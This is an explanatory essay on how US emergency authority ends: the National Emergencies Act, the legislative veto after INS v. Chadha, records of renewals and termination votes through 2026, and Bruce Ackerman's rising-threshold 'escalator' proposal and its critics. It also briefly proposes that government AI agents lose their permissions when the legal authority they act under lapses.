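# Automatic Expiry and Reversal of Government Actions Taken Under Emergency Authority

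## How emergency authority ends in US law, and what automatic expiry would change

Emergency authority is legal power that a government may use only while a declared emergency is in force. Legislatures usually grant it in advance, for events such as wars, banking panics and epidemics, and intend it to be temporary. It often lasts for decades because ending it takes a deliberate act, and the people who can end it seldom have much reason to. Under one proposed remedy, emergency authority would end on a set date unless the legislature renewed it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. AI systems carrying out emergency measures would stop when the authority ended and undo what they could. US law already contains a form of automatic expiry, but it is weak for fairly specific reasons.

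### The National Emergencies Act

Most of an American president's emergency powers are standby powers, granted by statute but available only after the president formally declares a national emergency. A declaration can allow the president to seize property, control production, restrict travel or send forces abroad (Relyea, 2007, *National Emergency Powers*). Woodrow Wilson issued the first such proclamation in February 1917, over a shortage of merchant shipping, and Congress ended it in 1921 along with other wartime measures. Later proclamations did not end as cleanly. Harry Truman's, issued in December 1950 for the Korean War, was still in force two decades later, and presidents used it for the war in Vietnam (Little, 2025, *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them*).

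*Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) traces the reform legislation to 1970, when Richard Nixon cited a supply law from the Civil War, which had a clause for emergencies, as his authority to pay for operations in Cambodia. In 1972 the Senate set up a special committee to study what would happen if Truman's emergency, the only one anyone knew to be in force, ended. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) lists four emergencies that were in force: Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's, and two of Nixon's, one from 1970 over a postal strike and one from 1971 over currency and foreign trade. Nobody had an up-to-date list of the powers involved either, so the committee's staff ran keyword searches over Air Force computer tapes of the US Code, checked the results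 by hand, and found 470 provisions. One let the president close any station for wire communications. Another let the president declare parts of the country military zones, where breaking an executive order could mean a year in jail.

Gerald Ford signed the resulting law, the U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976), that September. It ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, but only after two years. According to a file on the bill at the Ford Library Museum, Congress needed that time to pass permanent laws where the government could not do without the old powers. Slater, in *The National Emergencies Act of 1976*, similarly worried that "temporary" powers gradually work their way into the daily running of government. An expiry rule has to account for this, because after long enough some ordinary administration depends on emergency authority and would be disrupted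 if that authority ended abruptly.

To declare a new emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not vote on the declaration. Before using any emergency powers, the president must name the statutes that grant them, either in the proclamation or in a later order. The declaration makes available only the powers in the named statutes, but the president can name more statutes in further orders.

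There is plenty to choose from. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, puts the number of available powers at more than 130, and Little puts it at 150 or more. Many declarations serve to impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out how that statute works: the president identifies an unusual and extraordinary threat, mainly from abroad, declares an emergency over it, and may then block or prohibit transfers and withdrawals of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. (The Court held in the same case that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.)

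Each emergency expires automatically on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The notice requires no vote or new evidence, and presidents may repeat it without limit. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979 is still in effect.

As a check on emergency power, the National Emergencies Act requires that every six months each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that members were deliberately forcing themselves to face the problem at regular intervals. Congress has not kept to that schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found two such reviews, both by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which reported on them in 1980, and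 then no public record of another until 2005. The committee's chairman in 1980, Frank Church, had co-chaired the special committee behind the Act. Both houses now seem to read the clause as allowing a vote every six months but not requiring one.

Members who want a vote on ending an emergency can use a fast-track procedure. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a termination resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote on it. The other chamber follows the same schedule, and a simple majority is enough for passage. These rules are meant to keep a hostile committee or a filibuster from blocking the resolution. But nothing enforces the deadlines, and either house can set them aside like any of its other rules. In June 2021, the House disabled the procedure for one resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. After the sponsor introduced an identical resolution two days later,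 the House disabled the procedure for every resolution on that emergency.

### The legislative veto and its removal

In 1976 a termination resolution was much stronger than it is now, because Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which never goes to the president. IEEPA originally contained the same device, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026). Lawyers call it a legislative veto. Congress gives the executive a broad power by statute but keeps the ability to cancel particular uses of it by its own vote. Between 1932 and 1975 Congress put 295 such procedures into 196 statutes.

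The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case that had nothing to do with emergencies. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974, partly because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law let either house of Congress overrule such a decision, and in December 1975, three days before the deadline, the House overruled the suspensions for Chadha and five others. Members had no printed text of the resolution, held no debate and took no recorded vote.

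Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's resolution was legislative in purpose and effect. It changed the legal position of people outside Congress, namely Chadha, who would otherwise have stayed, and the Attorney General, who now had to deport him. Without the veto clause, Congress could have done this only by passing a law. The Constitution requires both houses to pass legislation (bicameralism) and then present it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). It lets one house act alone only to bring impeachments, try them, and approve appointments and treaties. Because these exceptions are explicit, Burger inferred that there are no others. He was willing to grant that the legislative veto was useful, but held that this did not make it constitutional.

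The list of statutes with legislative vetoes attached to Justice Byron White's dissent includes the National Emergencies Act. The Act's veto met the bicameralism requirement because both houses had to pass it, but it took the form of a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president. On Burger's reasoning, that is enough to make it unconstitutional. The Court also held the immigration veto severable, meaning that it could strike out the clause and leave the rest of the statute in force. The *Texas Law Review* essay *Delegation Running Ratchet* points out that the delegated power therefore survived without the check Congress had attached to it.

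Congress itself made much the same change to emergency law. An amendment of August 1985, which govinfo records in the notes to the US Code, replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution "enacted into law", meaning one that the president has signed or that Congress has passed over a veto. Its sponsor was Senator Charles Mathias, the special committee's other co-chairman, whose reasons the Congressional Research Service reprints. He thought that *Chadha* required the change and that it would make little difference, since a Congress that wanted to end an emergency and a president who did not would reach an impasse under either kind of resolution. He was right if the concurrent resolution already had no legal force, but badly wrong if the comparison is with the Act as Congress wrote it in 1976, which let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature.

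### The arithmetic of a veto

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes, as the table assumes, an override needs 67 senators, so 34 can keep an emergency in force even if the other 66 and the entire House vote to end it. Likewise, 146 of the 435 House members can block an override on their own.

| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to end an emergency the president wants to keep |
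|---|---|---|
| The Act as passed in 1976 | Continues on the president's notice | 51 senators and 218 representatives vote to end it |
| The Act since 1985 | Continues on the president's notice | 67 senators and 290 representatives vote to end it |
| Expiry unless a majority of each house renews | Ends | 51 senators or 218 representatives vote against renewal |

Donald Trump's 2019 emergency over the southern border tested the post-1985 rule. Both houses voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. The Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second, seven votes short. More recently, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both houses had voted to overturn Trump's tariffs on Canada, again without veto-proof majorities.

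Justice Neil Gorsuch has called this the "retrieval problem". A bare majority and a willing president can delegate a power, but Congress then needs a supermajority to take it back. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Recipe for a Republic* (2026) reprints a passage from his concurrence in *Learning Resources* in which he compares Congress with a private principal, who can simply withdraw an overreaching agent's authority. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the same case that, on the government's reading of IEEPA, only a veto-proof majority could restrain the president's tariff power. Only Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion.

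Dreeben and colleagues think the problem is exaggerated, because Congress can withhold money, investigate and hold up nominations. In 2011 it used a spending bill to restrict transfers of detainees from Guantánamo Bay, and Barack Obama signed it despite his objections because he did not want funding to lapse. Presidents also sometimes cooperate. Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, although the House had passed it by only 229 to 197. These examples show that Congress has influence, but they are less relevant to how emergency authority ends. Withholding money or holding hearings makes the authority harder to use but leaves it in force, and withholding money probably does little to prevent actions such as freezing bank accounts, which cost the government little. When Biden signed the resolution, he had already announced that the emergency would end a month later.

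### What automatic expiry would change

Some time limits take effect automatically. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, an example in *Delegation Running Ratchet*, allows the president to impose a temporary import surcharge for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which let the president control wages and prices, expired in 1974. Limits like these avoid the *Chadha* problem because the deadline is part of the statute that granted the power, which both houses passed and presented to the president. Expiry therefore requires no new bill that the president could veto.

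The essay treats the National Emergencies Act as the opposite of automatic expiry, a limit that works only if Congress acts. This slightly understates the anniversary clause, under which an emergency does expire by default. The clause's defect is that the president, whose authority is about to expire, also decides whether to renew it. The proposal would give that decision to Congress, as several reform bills would, and would raise the vote required for successive renewals, for example from a simple majority for the first to three-fifths for a later one. Enacting such a rule would require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in Congress to override a veto.

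The other half of the proposal covers AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools) that governments use for emergency work. Each agent's permission would be tied to a particular legal authority and would end when that authority lapsed, whether by date, failed renewal, revocation or court ruling. The rule would not itself cause a lapse, so if the president can renew an emergency by notice every year, the agent's permission renews too. But it could prevent an agency from carrying on after a lapse out of habit or because nobody remembered to switch the system off.

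No known government runs the full scheme, so the evidence comes from its parts: the record of renewals, constitutional theory and practice, experiments with AI agents, software engineering, legal disputes over when authority lapsed, and past attempts to reverse government measures on a large scale.

Ending an emergency authority does not by itself undo what was done under it. Suppose an AI agent acting under IEEPA freezes a small importing firm's bank account because one of the firm's owners is a foreign national under sanctions. The firm cannot use the $300,000 in the account, so it misses payroll and loses its suppliers. It goes bankrupt after four months, two months before the emergency authority lapses.

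Stopping means that the agent takes no further action under the lapsed authority, so it freezes no more accounts. The firm's account stays frozen, because the freeze is an entry in the bank's records and the bank will keep refusing withdrawals long after the agent has shut down. The Act requires little more than stopping. Powers must "cease to be exercised", but earlier actions stand.

Reversal goes further than expiry because it means restoring the situation that would exist if the government had never frozen the account. Lifting the freeze is the easy part, but it is itself an action, so the agent would need a second permission that outlasts the emergency authority and covers only undoing. The agent would also need a record of what it had done. The Act requires the president and the agencies to keep an index of significant orders and rules, but one frozen account would not be in it. Lifting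 the freeze will not bring the business back, because the $300,000 goes to the bankruptcy trustee and on to the creditors, and by now the staff have other jobs and the customers have other suppliers.

The remaining option is compensation, a payment or other remedy for an effect that nobody can reverse. Software could lift the freeze within a second of the lapse, but somebody would have to value the lost business and judge whether it would have failed anyway. A court or Congress would have to decide whether the government owes the owners anything, and which budget the money would come from.

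## The record of renewals and attempts to end emergencies

Presidents have declared 91 national emergencies since 1976, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running table from the Brennan Center, a research institute at New York University's law school. In late June 2026, 51 of the 91 were clearly in force. Of those, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty.

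About nine in ten of the emergencies rest on IEEPA, the sanctions statute. The table marks those that did not involve IEEPA with an asterisk, and its seven asterisks would leave 84 of the 91. That count is slightly too high. The 2025 emergency at the southern border has no asterisk, although Trump cites only the National Emergencies Act for it in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026), and the energy emergency from the same day probably needs an asterisk too. Excluding those two leaves 82 of the 91 declared and 46 of the 51 in force. Among the 24 oldest, 22 rest on IEEPA. The exceptions are the military emergency that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one from 1996 that controls the movement of ships with respect to Cuba.

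Published totals differ because people count different things. The Brennan Center counts declarations, so Iran appears three times, and Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China appear as three emergencies. A count of renewal notices would be lower, since one notice in January 2026 renewed five declarations. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026), a bulletin for immigration lawyers, lists them by number. Some cases are also borderline. The Brennan Center at first left out George W. Bush's 2005 declaration after Hurricane Katrina because it did not cite the Act, but later added it, partly because Bush cited the Act when he revoked the declaration.

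The count of 51 leaves out six doubtful entries. Four are emergencies that no president seems to have ended or renewed, including the one Barack Obama declared over the 2009 swine flu. The other two are recent orders with no renewal on record, one of which the table lists as a modification of an earlier order. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gave a total of 48 in March 2026. All 51 emergencies were declared in January 2026 or earlier, so new declarations cannot explain the difference.

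### How emergencies have ended

The remaining 34 emergencies ended, 32 of them when a president revoked his own or a predecessor's order. At least four of those revocations only replaced one emergency with another on the same subject. Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, with the president's signature.

The table records one expiry by default. In June 2000 Bill Clinton declared an emergency to protect Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. Obama let it expire in June 2013, but he had declared a new emergency a year earlier that protected the same property. The four emergencies that nobody ended or renewed presumably expired in the same way. That makes about five expiries by default in the Act's history, apparently all in cases where the president had no further use for the declaration. The proposed rule would have to end emergencies that a president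 wanted to keep, and the table contains no case of the anniversary clause doing that.

A list of emergencies still in force also makes emergencies look more permanent than they are, because it omits the ones that ended. Of the 41 declared at least twenty years before the table's latest entries, 12 were still in force. Bush's Katrina declaration lasted two months. But presidents are now declaring emergencies faster than before. A New York Times analysis of the same data, carried by The Spokesman-Review, found that presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Trump's second term. The table lists 11 in the first 17 months of his second term.

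### Iran and the post-9/11 emergency

Carter declared the Iran emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and froze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981 under a set of agreements with Iran. In the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, Trump extends the emergency for another year on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, but the notice does not mention it.

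Clinton declared a separate Iran emergency in March 1995, originally over investment in Iranian oil. Presidents have widened it with six later orders, most recently in February 2026, and they renew it separately each year. The Brennan Center considers that this emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018. Obama had renewed it for one year on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office, and Trump did not renew it again until March 12, 2018. However, the Act counts from the anniversary of the declaration, March 15, rather than from the date of the last renewal. Both notices came within the ninety days before that anniversary, so under the Act there seems to have been no gap.

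The post-9/11 emergency is mainly about military manpower. Bush declared it on September 14, 2001, and used it to call reserve forces to active duty. Nine days later he declared a separate emergency for sanctions on terrorists and their supporters. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Trump had continued the military emergency in September 2026 on the ground that "the terrorist threat continues". His notice a year earlier, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), gave the same reason in the same words. Readers cannot tell from the notices whether officials reviewed the threat carefully each time or only changed the dates on the previous year's notice.

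Presidents sometimes renew an emergency after the original measures have ended. In 2014 Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi development funds but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. In March 2026 Trump renewed the emergency he had used to impose worldwide tariffs, a month after he ended the tariffs because of the Supreme Court's ruling. The number of renewals is therefore a poor measure of how much agencies are using the powers, since a single declaration may support anywhere from zero to thousands of frozen accounts.

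The count also doesn't show what would have happened without renewal. If the 1979 Iran emergency had expired in the 1980s, Congress might have replaced it with a permanent sanctions law, and a firm with a frozen account might have been no better off.

### Votes to end an emergency

Congress has voted on few emergencies, and the main votes since 2019 all concerned recent ones. Each row gives the votes for and against ending the emergency.

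| Emergency and date of votes | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern border, February and March 2019 | 59–41 | 245–182 | Trump vetoed it and the House failed to override |
| Southern border, September 2019 | 54–41 | 236–174 | Trump vetoed it and the Senate failed to override |
| COVID-19, early 2023 | 68–23 | 229–197 | Biden signed it |
| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | 51–48 | No vote in 2025 | Stalled in the House |
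| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | 49–49 | No vote in 2025 | Failed on a tie |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | 52–48 | No vote in 2025 | Stalled in the House |
| Canada tariffs, October 2025 and February 2026 | 50–46 | 219–211 | Each house passed its own resolution |
| Worldwide tariffs, October 2025 | 51–47 | No vote in 2025 | Stalled in the House |

The border emergency is the clearest case of a president using emergency powers against the wishes of Congress. Goitein (2025) recounts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Trump declared it to get around Congress's repeated refusals to give him the money he asked for. The emergency survived both votes to end it. Trump renewed it on January 15, 2021, and Biden ended it five days later, on his first day in office. Trump declared a new border emergency on the day he returned to office in 2025. That day he also ended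 an emergency over violence in the West Bank, which Biden had renewed less than a week before.

Most of the tariff resolutions never got as far as a veto. The Senate passed four of them in 2025, but the House had suspended the fast-track procedure and took no vote that year. In February 2026 the House passed its own resolution on Canada, more than three months after the Senate's. The court ruling against the tariffs came later that month and removed much of the reason to continue. The Canada, Brazil and worldwide-tariff emergencies were still in force in June.

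The single success, on COVID-19, is weak evidence that Congress can end an emergency, because Biden was already about to end that one.

### The June 2026 resolution on Iran

In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to end American participation in the war with Iran. The House voted 215 to 208 on June 3, with four Republicans joining the Democrats, according to ABC News' *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war* (2026). The Senate followed on June 23, by 50 to 48. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that a White House official said the vote had "no significance" and attributed the result to Republican absences. Two Republican senators did not vote, and if both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

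The White House could dismiss U.S. Congress' *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) because it is a concurrent resolution and so never went to the president. It relies on section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law under which Congress can direct the president to withdraw forces from hostilities that it has not authorized. Section 5(c) is a legislative veto of the kind that Congress removed from the National Emergencies Act after *Chadha*, and it is open to the same constitutional objection.

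After *Chadha*, a majority in both houses is therefore not enough to overrule the president under either law. The president can veto a resolution passed under the emergencies law, as Trump did in 2019, and can ignore one passed under section 5(c). Congress has also passed joint resolutions on wars, for Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both.

Not all lawyers agree that section 5(c) has lost its legal force. Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* reported that legal experts still considered the matter unsettled, and PolitiFact (2026) notes that courts have repeatedly declined to rule on whether the War Powers Resolution is constitutional. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that a resolution without the force of law may still have legal effects. The executive branch accepts in its own arguments that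 a president has less authority to use force when Congress is opposed, and some federal courts have suggested that such opposition might make them more willing to hear a case.

None of this visibly affected the war. The official had also argued in June that there were no hostilities to end, because a ceasefire had stopped them on April 7. In July Trump declared the ceasefire over. The House then passed a second resolution, by 214 to 208, and the Senate rejected a similar one, by 47 to 49, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). In November the Senate rejected another, by 48 to 51, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026).

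The ceasefire argument also affects automatic expiry under the War Powers Resolution. Without authorization from Congress, a president must generally withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal. The ceasefire came 38 days after the war began, so if hostilities ended then, the 60-day limit was never reached.

The episode is an imperfect guide to emergency powers, because the White House claimed that the Constitution itself gives the president authority to fight Iran. A president who freezes a bank account under IEEPA is using a power that Congress granted by statute, and has a much weaker claim to keep using it once the statute's conditions are no longer met.

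### Is Congress blocked or content?

None of the votes in the table concerned any of the 24 emergencies that are more than ten years old. If the veto were the main reason those emergencies survive, one would expect at least a few failed attempts to end them. The votes of 2019, 2025 and 2026 do suggest that Congress wants to end some newer emergencies and cannot. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) urges Congress and the courts to rein in a president whose use of emergency powers has exceeded his predecessors'.

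Most of the 24 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or traffickers, and sanctions are popular in Congress. In 2017 the House voted 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2 for a law tightening sanctions on Iran, Russia and North Korea. A member who moved to end the Belarus emergency would in effect be proposing to unfreeze the property of people the U.S. government accuses of undermining Belarusian democracy. Few members would want that on their record, whatever they thought of emergency powers in general.

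Congress's silence is still fairly weak evidence that it approves of an emergency. Members may not act because floor time is scarce, a veto is likely, and the people under sanctions are mostly foreigners who cannot vote. Congress has also skipped nearly all of its six-monthly reviews, leaving little record of what members thought about any particular emergency. The sanctions explanation doesn't fit the post-9/11 emergency well, since that emergency concerns American reservists.

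Congress seems mostly content with the old sanctions emergencies but blocked from ending several of the new ones. If renewal had required a majority of each house, and members had voted on it as they voted on termination, the border emergency would have ended in 2019, and the Senate alone would have ended the Canada, Brazil and worldwide-tariff emergencies in 2025. The sanctions emergencies would probably have been renewed easily.

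That assumes members would vote the same way if their votes decided the outcome. A senator who expects a veto, or expects the House to do nothing, can vote to end an emergency at little risk. The Senate voted against the tariffs by margins of only three or four votes, and those majorities might have disappeared if the votes had determined whether the tariffs stayed in place.

If Congress had to renew each of the 51 emergencies in force every year, each house would hold about one vote a week. Congress would probably combine the renewals into a few large bills, much as Trump renewed five declarations with one notice. A member who wanted to end the tariffs on Canada might then have to vote against the sanctions on North Korea too.

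## Rising renewal thresholds in theory and practice

Most of the old sanctions emergencies would probably survive a simple-majority vote, but a stricter rule would make each renewal harder than the last. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, developed the best-known version after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and called it the "supermajoritarian escalator" in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004).

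Ackerman designed the rising renewal threshold mainly for the aftermath of a large terrorist attack, when he expected the government to detain suspects on evidence too thin for an ordinary arrest. He was willing to allow this for 45 or 60 days per person, with compensation for the innocent, but he worried that the power would outlast the panic. The Roman Republic had addressed a similar worry by limiting its dictators to six months in office, with no renewal. Ackerman counted about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed. But he thought it would be odd for a modern country to replace an experienced leader during a crisis, so he looked for a check in the legislature instead.

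### Ackerman's schedule

Under Ackerman's proposal, the president may act alone for one week if Congress is in session and for two weeks if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority in Congress approves it. In the Yale article, that approval lasts "two or three months". Extending the emergency for another two months requires a 60 percent vote, the two months after that require 70 percent, and every later extension requires 80 percent. A shorter version in The American Prospect sets the first approval at two months, and Ackerman says there that he is not committed to the details.

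The table uses two-month periods. It assumes that every member votes and that each house has to reach the threshold separately.

| Vote | Months after first approval | Share needed | Senators who can end the emergency | Representatives who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 0 | Majority | 50 | 218 |
| First renewal | 2 | 60% | 41 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 4 | 70% | 31 | 131 |
| Later renewals | 6, then every 2 | 80% | 21 | 88 |

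The 50 in the first row becomes 51 if the vice president would break a tie in favor of the emergency. Even the first row is a large change from the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto, and expiry by default alone produces that change.

Suppose a bomb goes off on March 1 and the president acts alone for a week. On March 8 the Senate approves the emergency by 92 votes to 8. Renewal requires 60 votes on May 8 and gets 81. On July 8 it requires 70 and gets 69, so the authority lapses four months after Congress first approved it. Under a simple-majority rule, it would have been renewed. Under current law, the 31 senators who voted no would need 36 more votes, and two-thirds of the House, to end the emergency over a president's veto.

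### Why the threshold rises

Ackerman thought a vote every two months would do some good by itself, because politicians and the press would have to ask each time whether the state of emergency was still necessary. But a bare majority might keep approving extensions, and a long run of approvals could make emergency powers look like a normal part of government. The harm to detainees also grows with time. Someone can usually pick up where they left off after a week in detention, but after six months they may have lost a job and fallen out of touch with friends.

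Several of his reasons concern incentives. A governing party can campaign on an emergency by telling voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. It loses much of that advantage if it needs the opposition's votes to extend the emergency. A president who will need the support of 70 or 80 percent of legislators in a few months also has a reason to use the powers sparingly, since each abuse may turn some of them against renewal.

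The escalator also helps legislators who dislike emergency powers but fear looking weak. They can vote yes at the start, when the measure would pass without them, and vote no later, after showing that they take the threat seriously. Ackerman imagines a legislator who has voted twice to continue and now says "enough is enough", and the emergency ends even though the vote is 79 to 21 in favor of continuing it.

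He saw that rising thresholds would also give a government more reason to hide what it had done, because it would need more opposition votes at each renewal. So he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and let them nominate three candidates for each chair, from whom the governing party would choose the least objectionable. The committees would see every document immediately and report to their colleagues before each vote. If AI agents carried out the emergency measures, the committees could also use the logs needed for reversal.

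### Broad support and necessity

Ackerman predicted that the escalator would end emergencies within six or eight months except in the most awful circumstances. That depends on support falling as the attack recedes. To show that enough members would be willing to vote no, he cites the American Civil Liberties Union's scorecard for the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed September 11. On 15 civil liberties issues, 115 representatives sided with the ACLU at least 80 percent of the time, and 44 senators sided with it on at least three issues out of five. Both figures are well above the 88 representatives and 21 senators who could end an emergency at the top step. But scoring well with the ACLU is much easier than voting to end an emergency a few months after an attack.

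The votes on the PATRIOT Act itself are probably a better guide. It passed in October 2001 by 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, enough to clear 80 percent in both. When the provisions with an expiry date came up for renewal, the House approved the new version by 251 to 174 in December 2005 and the Senate by 89 to 10 the following March. The House majority was 59 percent, just short of Ackerman's first raised threshold. Support fell in both houses, but much more in the House. Because the votes were four years apart, they don't show how a vote after six months would have gone.

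Support for some emergencies may never fall. If 85 percent of each house votes for a sanctions emergency every two months, the emergency never ends, because the required majority stops rising at 80 percent. Such support is plausible, given the near-unanimous votes for the 2017 sanctions law. Ackerman's argument that modern societies are too divided to sustain 80 percent support for long assumes that many voters feel the burden of the emergency, whereas sanctions fall mostly on people who live abroad.

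The rule can also end an emergency too early. If an epidemic is still spreading and 78 senators want to keep the quarantine powers, the other 22 can end them, either because they doubt the need or because they want something unrelated in return for their votes. The escalator therefore measures how broad the support for an emergency is, and only indirectly whether the emergency is necessary. Broad support is a reasonable proxy for necessity when members represent the people who bear the burden and are well informed about it, but it is a poor proxy for sanctions.

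A higher final threshold would end more of the popular emergencies, but at 95 percent any six senators could end one. A fixed time limit would end all of them. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and a single extension of 60. Ackerman objects that a fixed limit ends an emergency "regardless of real-world conditions", which gives the government a reason to break the law if the danger is still there. He preferred a rule that an overwhelming majority could satisfy for as long as the danger lasted, although such a rule could also let an emergency continue because it is popular.

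### Ackerman's critics

The *Yale Law Journal* published two long responses a few months later, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) and *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004). Both responses favored relying on the courts. Ackerman answered them in the same issue with *This Is Not a War* (2004).

Tribe and Gudridge doubted that a supermajority rule would restrain anyone. They cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how groups become more extreme as the dominant opinion overwhelms the doubters, so that requiring 80 percent support might help to produce it. Ackerman replied that Sunstein's evidence came from juries, whose members are new to the job and shut in a room together, whereas legislators hear from competing interests all day. He also pointed out that if supermajority rules led doubters to join the majority, the two-thirds rule would make veto overrides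 more likely, and nobody proposes to abolish it for that reason. His reply seems right to me about the mechanism, and the failed overrides of 2019 are consistent with it.

They also expected emergency votes to decay into a "fairly empty political exercise". Ackerman thought angry constituents would prevent this, because curfews would disrupt their lives and detainees would denounce their treatment when they were released after 45 days. His argument is plausible for mass detention in the United States, but much less so for the Belarus sanctions.

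Cole found from the record that Congress usually rallies around the president in a crisis and that it had ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. Ackerman agreed on both points but argued that expiry by default changes who needs the vote. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president loses nothing when Congress skips a review. Under the escalator, a skipped vote ends the emergency, so the president will insist that Congress hold one. This answers the complaint about skipped reviews well, although it doesn't ensure that Congress considers the vote carefully.

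Cole also argued that different powers need different time limits. Ackerman conceded that some money might be wasted if, for example, the government built checkpoints around the nation's reservoirs and Congress ended the emergency after two months. He still wanted one vote on the whole package of powers, because voters can follow a single yes or no but would lose track of a dozen separate extensions. A single package would also give every AI agent working on the emergency the same expiry date, however long its task took.

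Cole objected on moral grounds to detention on thin evidence, which he thought wrong however many legislators voted for it. Ackerman compared such detention to quarantining a laboratory's neighbors after a virus escapes, even though each neighbor is unlikely to carry it. They disagreed about what an emergency law should permit, and a rising threshold could accompany much narrower powers.

A more practical problem is that the government may have other laws to use. Cole listed several, including the statutes on immigration and on detaining material witnesses. A review in The New York Review of Books likewise objected that Ackerman's plan would not stop officials from claiming extraordinary powers elsewhere. Ackerman accepted the point and concluded that Congress would have to repeal or narrow the competing laws at the same time, because otherwise a president would never ask for an emergency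 with such strict conditions.

*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2006), a response to Ackerman's later book, argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. On this view, a proposal defeats itself if the motives and opportunities its author ascribes to politicians would also keep them from carrying it out. If presidents seek more power and frightened legislators grant it, it is hard to see why the same people would pass the escalator, or leave it alone once it got in their way.

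In articles published in 2004, Ackerman hoped that the Supreme Court would reject President George W. Bush's claim that he could detain American citizens on his own authority, forcing Bush to bargain with Congress for a limited power. The Court gave Ackerman only some of what he wanted. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, decided that June, a plurality held that Congress had already authorized the detention of some citizens captured in Afghanistan, though the government owed them a hearing. That left Bush with less reason to bargain, and Congress has not enacted rising renewal thresholds since.

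A defender of rising thresholds can still argue that Vermeule's objection depends on timing. People who write constitutions after a period of abuse may remember having emergency powers used against them, and they do not know who will hold office next. South Africa and Kenya both adopted rising thresholds in those circumstances.

### Repeal by simple majority

Ackerman wanted Congress to pass the escalator as an ordinary statute, which a later statute could repeal. A repeal bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and a simple majority in the House. If a renewal got 75 Senate votes when it needed 80, those 75 senators could abolish the thresholds and continue the emergency, provided the House and the president agreed. The steps at 70 and 80 percent therefore add little legal protection against a government determined to keep its powers.

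Lawyers call a rule entrenched if later legislatures cannot change it in the ordinary way. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) reexamined the principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. As Ackerman describes Posner and Vermeule's position, Congress could require a supermajority to repeal a supermajority rule. That would solve Ackerman's problem, but he thought they were wrong about the Constitution.

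His own answer is political. Senators who would vote for another two-month extension might hesitate to repeal a law that Congress had passed in calmer times to guard against panic. If the law survived one or two attempts at repeal, later majorities would find it harder to attack. If Congress did repeal it, the Supreme Court could treat the repeal as a warning and examine the detentions more strictly. He is not sure any of this would work. In his reply to the critics, he lists repeal in a panic among his remaining worries, along with "supplementary" laws that would leave the escalator in place but grant similar powers outside it.

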